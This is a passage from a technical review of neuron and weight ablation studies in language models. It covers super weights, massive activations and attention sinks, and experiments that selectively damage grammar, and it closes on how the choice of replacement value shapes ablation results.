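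Qin and colleagues ran control experiments closer to ordinary neuron ablation, zeroing outputs of the two matrices that feed the neurons. Each gated neuron multiplies one output from each matrix, so zeroing either output silences it. Zeroing the ten top-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3-billion one. Zeroing the top 1,000 raised it to 307 and 498, respectively. This damage is serious, but far less than zeroing four down_proj outputs caused.

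Zeroing 1,000 randomly chosen units in the smaller Llama gave less consistent results. Perplexity averaged 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191, presumably because a minority of the draws included an important neuron.

### Super weights

Removing even a single weight can severely damage a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

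They call such a weight a super weight. The one in Llama-7B is in the down_proj matrix of the third MLP block, where it is component 3968 of the write vector of neuron 7003. That neuron has an unusually large activation, and the weight amplifies it further, so the product of the activation $a_{7003}$ and the weight $v_{7003,\,3968}$ dominates that component of the block's output:

$$y_{3968} \approx a_{7003}\, v_{7003,\,3968}$$

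This makes super weights easy to find. The researchers run one prompt through the model and look for a block in which both the input and the output of down_proj have an extreme value. Most models they examined had at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. The chat models they checked had them in the same places as their base models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports something similar on a larger scale. In models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, or experts, a very small number of the experts are crucial.

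In a later paper, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. When they zeroed the two largest down_proj weights in each of five models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, perplexity and accuracy barely changed.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. In five other models they zeroed the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, for example, perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. The researchers chose the weights differently in the two groups of models, and this alone could explain the different results. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, did collapse when Qin and colleagues chose units by noise sensitivity. Subramanian and colleagues do establish that size is a poor way to find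 critical weights. Their other test supports the published method, because in OLMo-1B nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

### Massive activations

The extreme value that a super weight produces is an example of a massive activation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very few values inside a model can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, and gave them this name. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in the same model writes to coordinate 2533.

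Gated neurons can produce such values because they multiply two factors. If both factors depend on the same direction in the input, doubling the input along that direction roughly quadruples the activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the MLP blocks that create the spikes in Llama 2 7B as quadratic amplifiers of this kind. The massive values appear in so few places because few output coordinates have a high enough gain.

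Once a massive activation is in the residual stream, skip connections carry it through most of the later layers at nearly the same size. Its main known effect is on attention. At each token, an attention head's weights on the current and earlier tokens must sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when nothing in the context is relevant. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which then acts as an "attention sink". *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually attribute the sink to massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that the sink adds nearly the same thing to every later token, so it works like a constant term.

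*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested the link between massive activations and attention to the first token by clamping the three coordinates that carry those activations. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention from each token to itself and to the token before it hardly changed, and the freed attention spread thinly over the rest of the text. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 4 tokens to one over 47. Every later layer then receives a mixture of irrelevant tokens instead of a constant. The strength of the link depends on the architecture, however.

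The sink does not require massive activations in every design. In a small pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), changing how layers combine earlier outputs cut the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to the sink rose from 0.183 to 0.202. Massive activations therefore seem to be a way ordinary transformers learn to produce the sink, and other architectures may rely on them less.

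### Necessary for all text without carrying grammar

A unit can be necessary for grammatical text without containing any information about grammar. Unplugging a computer stops its spell checker, even though the power cable contains no spelling rules. The massive activations are nearly the same for every input, so they can't encode whether the subject of a particular sentence is plural.

The damage from removing a super weight also doesn't look like a loss of grammar. Yu and colleagues found that it made Llama-7B more likely to predict function words and punctuation: about twice as likely for "the", 5 times for the full stop and 10 times for the comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4 per cent probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. The model seems to have lost the ability to use context and fallen back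 on tokens that are common in any text.

An informal replication, *Superweight Surgery*, supports the same conclusion. It deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch to one row of weights. The patch recovered around 93 per cent of the lost performance without relearning the original value. So small a patch probably could not have taught the model English again. More likely, the knowledge was intact elsewhere and the model could not use it.

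The massive activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation it normally produces, the model regained about 42 per cent of the average accuracy it had lost. This figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tasks the restored model's scores match the original's to two decimal places, which is suspicious. On the other five, the recovery was about 31 per cent. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, so the restoration repaired about a tenth of the damage as measured by average loss per token. The super weight also affects the same coordinate at other tokens, but its effect there is less clear.

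Qin and colleagues' critical units strongly resemble this phenomenon, but it is less certain that they are the same. The units are mostly down_proj outputs, concentrated in the first and last layers, and the search found the same ones for every text longer than about ten tokens, in five languages. Masking them also destroyed language in other versions of the same model, both base and chat.

Perhaps the most telling experiment multiplied the critical units' outputs by various factors. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reversing the sign raised perplexity from 5.5 to 26, while zeroing the units raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing the sign changes each output twice as much as zeroing does, so it should have been at least as harmful if the outputs carried detailed information about the sentence. The model evidently depends more on the size of these values than on their sign. Normalisation would behave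 like this, since its divisor depends mainly on the squares of the values in the stream.

Qin and colleagues deny that their units are scale outliers. Their main evidence is that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors and overflow but not scale outliers, because a value can be enormous at any precision. They also removed normalisation from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This did not prevent the collapse, but normalisation remained everywhere else. Better evidence for their view is that zeroing up to 1,000 of the units with the largest activations did only modest damage in three models of about 70 billion parameters. However, if the ranking averaged activations over many tokens, it could have missed spikes that occur only at the first token, so comparing the coordinates directly would be more convincing.

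### When a selection method picks such a unit by accident

None of these researchers were trying to remove toxic text or false statements, but someone who is trying to could easily include a critical unit among the neurons they suppress. Suppose a researcher ranks the neurons in Llama-7B by average activation on toxic prompts. Neuron 7003 in the third block could rank near the top because its activation spikes, and zeroing it would cancel the super weight. The model would stop producing toxic text because it could no longer produce coherent text at all. The researcher might then report that toxicity and grammar are entangled, even though the neuron has no special connection to either. Critics make a similar objection to the claim that language models contain a dedicated "language network".

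Comparing neurons' activations on toxic and harmless text should be safer than ranking them by activation alone, because an activation that is about the same on both mostly cancels out. Ranking neurons by how much their removal changes the output risks selecting the units that all language depends on, since removing a super weight changes nearly every output.

If a targeted set of 200 neurons in Llama-7B included neuron 7003, the set would look uniquely important to language merely because it contained that neuron. The usual comparison with random sets won't reveal the mistake. The model has 352,256 neurons, so a random set of 200 would include neuron 7003 only about once in 1,760 draws.

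Testing units individually is not enough, because each of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would appear harmless when suppressed alone. A researcher who suppresses more units one at a time might see language collapse when the fourth critical unit is added and conclude that this was the grammar unit, although any of the four would have had the same effect if added last.

An easy precaution is to check the target set against Yu and colleagues' published list of super weights or, for models the list doesn't cover, to look for activation spikes at the first token. Measuring perplexity after adding each unit to the set would show when a collapse occurs. Moderate damping also seems much less risky than zeroing. Halving the outputs of all seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30 per cent of their normal size raised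 it to 2,194.

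## Experiments that damage grammar selectively

To show that some neurons matter specially for grammar, researchers have to suppress them and find that grammar suffers more than other abilities. The best evidence of this kind comes from Kong and colleagues, who altered 1 per cent of the neurons in three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models fell almost to chance on one grammar test but lost only a few points on average on questions about science, common sense and reading. Other researchers have looked for the units behind particular constructions, such as subject-verb agreement, mostly with weaker controls.

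### Neurons that pull similar inputs apart

Earlier work found a small group of neurons whose pre-activations (the weighted sums that enter the nonlinear function) have a distribution far from a bell curve. Researchers call them Wasserstein neurons, after the measure used to identify them.

To compute this measure, Kong and colleagues ran each model on Wikipedia text, recorded every neuron's pre-activation at every token, and rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form a standard bell curve. It is zero for a perfectly bell-shaped distribution and, on the simplest version of the measure, about 0.54 for a neuron that produces only two values, equally often.

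These neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs, a property called mapping difficulty. For two tokens with input vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ and pre-activations $y_i$ and $y_j$, the researchers divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs, then average over many random pairs:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \underset{(i,j)}{\mathrm{mean}} \left[ \frac{|y_i - y_j| \,/\, \mathrm{median}\,|\Delta y|}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \,/\, \max \lVert \Delta x \rVert} \right]$$

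The median and maximum over all the pairs only put the two distances on comparable scales. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1 per cent of neurons by Wasserstein distance largely overlapped with the top 1 per cent by mapping difficulty. Of the neurons in at least one of these sets, 67 to 83 per cent were in both.

One example is neuron 5176 in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B. Out of 1,000 random pairs of tokens, the ten that it separated most consisted mainly of grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of those pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much more negative than the other. Pythia's activation function, GELU, preserves some of this difference, since it turns −0.7 into about −0.17 but −3 into almost zero. If a researcher replaces both pre-activations with zero, the neuron's output is the same for both tokens, so later layers can no longer use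 it to distinguish them. Other neurons in the same layer separate "and", punctuation or numerals from other tokens.

Kong and colleagues call such neurons "entangled" because the neurons separate closely related inputs. This differs from entanglement in the sense of two functions sharing neurons, because a neuron can separate "for" from "the" whether or not it has any other function.

### Clamping only the negative values

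The researchers clamped negative pre-activations to zero in the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this affects about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. Clamping 2 per cent of the neurons was enough to double perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while doubling it in Qwen3 required clamping 5 per cent.

The experiment had two controls. The random control clamped an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. The perplexity-matched control clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, adding more until perplexity on Wikipedia text rose as much as under the Wasserstein clamp. Matching the rise required clamping about 20 per cent of all neurons in Qwen3, 35 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Mistral.

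The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs in which each model preferred the grammatical sentence. BLiMP is the broader of the two tests.

| Model | Test | Intact | Wasserstein clamp | Perplexity-matched control | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
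| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

The losses differ greatly between the two tests, although the abstract describes grammar as sharply degraded on both. Relative to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, Llama lost about 85 per cent of its margin on TSE and only 12 per cent on BLiMP. BLiMP also covers TSE's constructions (agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "ever"), which makes the gap harder to explain. A few constructions may dominate the TSE score, because it is the fraction of all pairs that the model gets right and some constructions may have many more pairs than others. Clamping only the first four layers of Llama raised the error on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that the clamp nearly destroyed some grammatical abilities and left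 most of the others in fair condition.

A further experiment suggests that the negative values carry information. The researchers reversed the sign of the activation function's negative outputs in the top 2 per cent of Wasserstein neurons in each layer, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing the sign preserves the size of each output, so it should largely preserve the statistics that normalisation uses. The sign of the Wasserstein neurons' outputs evidently matters, whereas for the critical units that Qin and colleagues found, size seems to matter more than sign. Some extra damage compared with the clamp is to be expected, though, because a reversal changes each output by twice as much.

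### The double dissociation

If the clamp harmed only grammar tests, the reason could be that grammar tests are more fragile, and that any damage of that size would show up there first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients who lose one ability and keep another. They address it by looking for a double dissociation, which is a pair of injuries with opposite patterns of impairment. If one injury impairs grammar more than reasoning and the other does the reverse, a difference in fragility cannot explain both.

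Kong and colleagues then tested whether the perplexity-matched control does more damage than the Wasserstein clamp outside grammar, using eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clamp raised the average error by about 4 percentage points and the control raised it by about 11. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 53.4 per cent to 48.6 per cent under the clamp and to 38.1 per cent under the control. The control had left grammar intact, so the two interventions produce opposite patterns of damage in this model. Losing one of the critical units that all language depends on cannot explain this result, because it would make the model do badly on everything.

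The pattern is stronger in Mistral, where the average loss was about 1 point under the clamp and 8 under the control. It mostly disappears in Qwen3, where the two average losses were 2.0 and 1.7 points and the clamp did more harm than the control on four of the eight tests. Qwen3's grammar was also damaged much less than the other two models', so the double dissociation is clear in two of the three models.

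TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is an exception in all three models. In Llama, error rose by about 5 points under the clamp and 2 under the control. This difference is weak evidence that truthfulness and grammar share neurons. Each score has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so the difference is unreliable on its own. In Mistral and Qwen3, the control also raised TruthfulQA scores above those of the intact model, although it lowered scores on all the other tests. A model that has forgotten some common misconceptions may repeat fewer of them, so damage can raise its score on this test.

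The perplexity match in Llama was only approximate. Clamping 35 per cent of the neurons matched the rise in perplexity, but the control model in the benchmark tests had 40 per cent clamped, so it had probably suffered somewhat more general damage than the model it was compared with. This makes its intact grammar more impressive, but the 11-point loss on other tasks is probably a little too high for a fair comparison.

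A more serious problem is that the matched control alters 20 to 50 times as many neurons as the Wasserstein clamp, and each has a much smaller effect. Perhaps any damage harms grammar when it is concentrated in a few influential neurons, and harms knowledge and reasoning when it is spread thinly over the model. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it alters as many neurons as the clamp but hardly affects perplexity. A decisive control would match the clamp in both number of neurons and effect on perplexity, with the neurons chosen by a criterion unrelated to Wasserstein distance.

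The researchers also clamped the same neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive points in training. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' distributions moved away from a bell curve, while damage from the two controls showed little or no such trend. This is suggestive, but clamping can do little damage to grammar that a model has not yet learned, so the damage would probably grow somewhat over training for any neurons that grammar comes to depend on.

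### Agreement and the units it shares

A model might use different units for each grammatical construction. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are dimensions of the residual stream at the output of each layer. Many neurons write to each dimension, so suppressing a dimension is a broader intervention than suppressing a neuron.

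The researchers adapted a technique from neuroscience that locates the brain's language regions by comparing responses to sentences and lists of nonwords. For each of the 67 constructions in BLiMP, they recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They averaged these sizes for each type of sentence, ranked the units by the difference between the two averages relative to its uncertainty, and kept the top 1 per cent. When they did this separately on two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the construction. When they assigned arbitrary labels to grammatical sentences instead, the overlap was about 1 per cent, as expected by chance.

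Different constructions mostly had different units. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 constructions, which is evidence against a general grammar unit. Agreement was the main exception. The units for one type of agreement, such as "these books", overlapped by 15 to 23 per cent with the units for other types, such as "the farmer smiles" or "the senators embarrassed themselves", but by only 6 to 8 per cent with the units for constructions that don't involve agreement.

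If different types of agreement share units, disrupting one type would probably disrupt the others. However, some of this sharing may have nothing to do with grammar. As a further control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in each sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. That is not far below the lowest overlap between types of agreement, so many of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

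To test whether the units matter, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on new sentences with the same construction. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Share of units zeroed | Units selected for the construction | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 per cent | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 per cent | 15.2 | 12.7 |

Zeroing the selected 0.5 per cent of units does more than five times as much damage as zeroing the same number at random. At 5 per cent the difference nearly vanishes, presumably because losing that much of the residual stream disrupts almost everything. These figures are averages, and the damage varies widely between models. Zeroing 1 per cent of the units lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.8.

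The replacement value also matters. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the units to an average activation instead of zero, performance fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random units, so this method gives much weaker evidence that the selected units are special. The researchers also didn't measure the effects on other constructions or on tasks other than grammar, so these experiments show that the units matter for a construction but not what else depends on them.

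Different languages also share some units. In Gemma, the units for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by about 10 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement. A researcher who tests a suppression only in English could therefore miss damage to grammar in other languages, especially closely related ones.

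### Real grammar and invented rules

Human grammar depends on how words group into phrases, not on counting words. For example, no known language forms a negative by putting a word in the fifth position of every sentence. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) used this fact in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* to separate grammar from the more general ability to learn rules about strings of words.

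Researchers gave six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten labelled examples and asked whether a new sentence followed the same rule. Some rules were ordinary grammar, which accepts "a woman reads a chapter" and rejects "a woman reads chapter a". Others were positional, such as one that accepts "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". For each rule, the researchers selected the 1 per cent of output dimensions of attention and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then fixed these at their average activation and repeated the test. Both kinds of rule use the same question, so damage to a model's ability to answer questions should affect them equally.

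In English, Italian and Japanese, fixing the units for ordinary grammar lowered accuracy on ordinary grammar significantly more than fixing the units for positional rules did. On positional rules, the effects of fixing the two sets of units did not differ significantly in any of the three languages (p = 0.73 in English). Fixing the units for ordinary grammar also lowered accuracy on English positional rules more than fixing random units did. The ablations therefore support a dissociation in only one direction, although the title calls the two mechanisms disjoint.

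This may be partly because the models were poor at positional rules to begin with. On the three English ones, the intact Llama 3.1 8B scored 83, 55 and 61 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A model already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so units it relied on for these rules might appear unimportant.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested sentences with made-up words, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". Fixing the activations of the units they had found with real English lowered accuracy on these sentences too, so the units evidently respond to structure and not just to familiar words. The researchers tested only judgments of grammaticality, so it is unclear whether the same units also support reasoning or knowledge.

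### Neurons for parts of speech

Suppression can also change which type of word a model predicts. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, took unfinished sentences from a corpus of British English, each ending just before a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They kept a sentence only if all ten completions by another language model used the same type of word as the original. For each type, they selected the neurons in Llama-3-8B that most often had a large influence on predictions, then discarded those whose influence didn't differ detectably between types.

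This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1 per cent of the total. When the researchers disabled them, the predicted word changed its part of speech in 41.2 per cent of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed it in 3.6 per cent. The effect was largest for adjectives, at 59 per cent, and smallest for nouns, at 22 per cent.

The researchers counted only changes in part of speech, so the 41.2 per cent does not measure how often the damaged model wrote ungrammatical text. Some changes are grammatical. For example, "The soup was" can be followed by the adjective "hot" or the verb "served". Errors are more likely than this example suggests, because the researchers chose sentences for which every completion had used the same part of speech, and many of these sentences may allow no other.

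The experiment also does not show that these neurons specialise in grammar. The statistical filter removed only about a fifth of the candidates. With 2,400 sentences, even a slight preference for one part of speech can be statistically detectable, so the final set may include neurons that influence nearly every prediction. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not report perplexity or performance on other tasks after the suppression. Severe general damage would also change many of a model's predictions, so a comparison at equal perplexity, like the one Kong and colleagues made, would be more informative.

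### Small communities of neurons

The most fine-grained evidence comes from groups of fewer than ten neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups that repeatedly work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages and estimated each neuron's influence on the most likely next token $\hat{y}$ as

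$$\left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. This approximates how much the prediction would change if the neuron's activation fell to zero. The researchers took the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked those that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting network into communities. They set aside 17 neurons that were influential for more than a fifth of the passages.

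The method produced thousands of communities, several of which handle a single point of grammar:

| Function | Neurons | Beginning of sentence | Next word before suppression | Next word after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise plural -s | 9 | Finally, some NGOs | are | leaders |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are | is |
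| Follow "an" with a vowel | 6 | Diagnostic services play an | essential | crucial |
| Recognise adverbial -ly | 8 | two independent normally | distributed | variables |

Without the plural community, the model evidently treats "NGOs" as "NGO", since "some NGO leaders" would be a natural phrase. The errors are narrow, in that without the community for "an", the model still chooses a word with a suitable meaning, but "an crucial" is ungrammatical.

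The researchers tested the "an" community most thoroughly. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Across 8,000 passages ending in "an", zeroing the community's six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four others that are nearly always influential, while zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six MLP blocks, produced a median divergence of just 0.053. The six neurons therefore accounted for nearly all of the blocks' effect on the next-word prediction in these passages.

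They also tested every combination of the six on a sample of 100 passages, with the rest of the six blocks still zeroed. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, even though one neuron alone could produce most of the group's effect. Removing the two most important raised the average divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. Not every community has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

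These results show that small groups of neurons can be essential for a specific grammatical choice, but they are weaker evidence about whether the groups do anything else. The full "an" community passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 passages, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". This doesn't rule out other functions, because a community must be sufficient as well as necessary to pass. If some of these neurons also contribute to other predictions alongside neurons outside the community, those predictions would fail the test of sufficiency and go uncounted. The search can't easily find shared neurons either, because at each level of detail it assigns a neuron to only one community.

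Communities also account for only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new passages, Shilov and colleagues found a community of at most 128 neurons that explained the contribution of at least one layer. With shuffled communities, the figure was 3 per cent. They classified the communities from one level of detail, which explained at most 5.7 per cent of all passages. Grammar accounted for 15.3 per cent of those explained passages, or fewer than one in 100 of all passages. The method may miss many other communities, particularly because it uses only the last token before the prediction.

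### Comparisons with aphasia

Some researchers have scored damaged models with tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. In January 2026, researchers claimed to have found similar patterns in damaged language models. In May 2026, a test of 112,426 outputs showed that damaging attention and damaging MLP blocks produced distinct profiles, but the models also differed greatly from human patients. The human syndromes are therefore at best a loose guide to what suppression does to a model.

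Attention and MLP blocks appear to contribute to different parts of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of both kinds of block and found most of the units for agreement in MLP blocks. Units for constructions that often link distant words, such as questions in which "what" stands far from its verb, were mostly in attention blocks. This makes sense, since only attention can move information between positions. Experiments on MLP neurons therefore examine only part of what the model uses for grammar.

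### Depth, model size and instruction tuning

Results differ on where grammar is located in a model. In the clamping experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers were by far the most sensitive, and damage accumulated as researchers clamped more layers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units for subject-verb agreement mainly in the final layers, units for several other constructions in the first layers, and few units in the middle. Most of the neurons in Shilov and colleagues' grammar communities are in the second half of the model. Saki Norouzi and colleagues tried to predict the next word's part of speech from which neurons were influential, and average accuracy rose from 73 per cent in the first five layers to 92 per cent in the last five.

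These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things. Damage in an early layer affects every later layer, so it can be severe even if the final grammatical choice happens near the output. The small communities are consistent with this explanation. All nine neurons that recognise plural -s are in the first seven layers, while the nine that choose between "is" and "are" are spread over almost the whole depth of the model. The model presumably has to identify a plural noun early so that it can use that information to choose a verb.

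Evidence on model size is limited. Larger Pythia models tend to have neurons with more extreme Wasserstein distances, but the clamping comparison covered only models of similar size. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may increase with scale, because their smallest model did not show selective damage and the newer Llama models did. Yet a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed selective damage, while Llama 2, with 7 billion, did not. The amount or quality of training data could explain these results equally well.

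These experiments barely address instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Most of them used base models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues included one instruction-tuned model, Phi-4-mini, which lost 5.5 points when they zeroed the selected units. That loss was in the middle of the range for their seven models, but they had no untuned version of Phi-4-mini to compare it with.

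### How concentrated grammar is, and what else its neurons do

Clamping experiments suggest that suppressing many neurons does not necessarily damage grammar, even though grammar might be especially exposed to side effects because every sentence uses it. When Kong and colleagues clamped 40 per cent of Llama's neurons, the model did much worse on other tasks, but its grammar scores rose slightly. Some parts of grammar seem to depend heavily on a small minority of neurons and much less on most others. This fits the theory that training gives frequent features cleaner representations. Shilov and colleagues similarly speculate that a model benefits from dedicating neurons to frequent functions that need exact answers, although they note that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

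The evidence that grammar is concentrated in a few neurons is strongest for particular constructions. Six neurons can determine whether a vowel follows "an", but no experiment has found a small set that supports grammar as a whole and nothing else. Even the Wasserstein clamp, the most selective intervention on a large set of neurons, left performance on most of BLiMP intact and lowered Llama's score on a reading test from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent. Poorer grammar might explain that drop, since a model has to parse a passage to answer questions about it, or the neurons might have other functions.

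Setting the positive pre-activations of the same neurons to zero raised perplexity more than clamping the negative ones did, so the intervention that damaged grammar left much of what these neurons contribute intact. The researchers did not test which abilities depend on the positive values. If some abilities unrelated to grammar do, zeroing a whole Wasserstein neuron would damage them as well as grammar, and the clamp would be selective because it leaves the positive values alone.

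When suppressing neurons to remove an unwanted behaviour, the risk to grammar therefore depends mainly on which neurons the selection method picks. A random set of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would include about two from the top 1 per cent by Wasserstein distance. A set chosen for its influence on toxic text might include many more, because such methods select influential neurons. None of these studies measured how much such sets overlap with the top 1 per cent, although anyone with access to a model's activations could do so before suppressing any neurons.

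## How much of the damage comes from the method of ablation

Some of the damage from ablating neurons comes from how the ablation is done. The value that replaces a neuron's activation can disrupt later layers regardless of what the neuron normally does, and a poor ranking method can fill the set of neurons to ablate with ones the model needs for all text. Ablation can also understate a neuron's importance, because later layers can compensate for its loss. These effects are large enough to change what an experiment seems to show.

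### States that never occur in training

Training adjusts a model's later layers to handle the activations that its earlier layers produce. It doesn't constrain how they handle activations that never occur during training, which researchers call out of distribution, so the later layers can respond to them arbitrarily.

Zeroing a neuron can easily cause damage by moving its activation far outside its usual range. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and stays between 4 and 6 on nearly all text. Only the variation between 4 and 6 carries information about the text. The average acts like a fixed offset that later layers have adapted to. Zeroing the neuron moves its activation 5 units from the average, at least five times as far as ordinary text does.

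The shifts from many neurons also combine. If 100 neurons each lose an average contribution of length 1, the residual stream moves by 10 (the square root of 100) when their write vectors are at right angles to each other, and by 100 when the vectors all point the same way.

Mean replacement avoids these average shifts, but it can still create combinations of activations that no text produces. Suppose exactly one of two neurons is active at each token, with an activation of 2, and each is active half the time. Mean replacement sets both to 1, so both are active at once, which never happened in training.

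Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a drop in performance after zero ablation cannot show whether the unit was important, because the unfamiliar values that zeroing introduces could alone have caused the drop.

### Comparing replacement values

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama measured how much the replacement value matters. The neurons they studied are components of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. They proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. If a neuron's activation is 0 for 60 per cent of tokens and 5 for the rest, peak ablation sets it to 0, while mean ablation sets it to 2, a value it never normally takes.

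The researchers replaced the activations of a randomly chosen half of these neurons and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. In the resampling conditions, the new activations came from running the model on random characters, random tokens or unrelated text written by a model.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B loss per token |
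|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 2.49 |
| Resampled, random characters | 26.0 | 27.0 | 4.52 |
| Resampled, random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 | 4.71 |
| Resampled, generated text | 29.9 | 17.9 | 5.88 |

In both models, peak ablation avoided about a quarter of the extra loss that zeroing caused, so at least that share of the damage came from the zeros rather than the missing information. The true share may be larger, since another constant might do less damage than the peak. Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least. The methods rank differently in other models. In an image model, the peak, the mean and zero did about equally well. In RoBERTa, an older text model, zeroing did less damage than the peak when the researchers replaced 90 per cent of the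 neurons.

Resampling gives poor results because, unlike a constant, the resampled activations carry detailed information about the wrong text. This happens even though the model really produces each of those activations. Resampling does much less damage when the other input differs in only one relevant way. If a researcher replaces activations from "The keys on the cabinet" with those from "The key on the cabinet", little changes except whether the subject is singular or plural. Hanna and colleagues recommend this version, which researchers call activation patching.

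Most of the attention neurons had activations centred on zero, so setting a random set of them to zero was fairly harmless. The choice of replacement value should matter more for a targeted set that contains many neurons with large average activations.

### The language-network dispute

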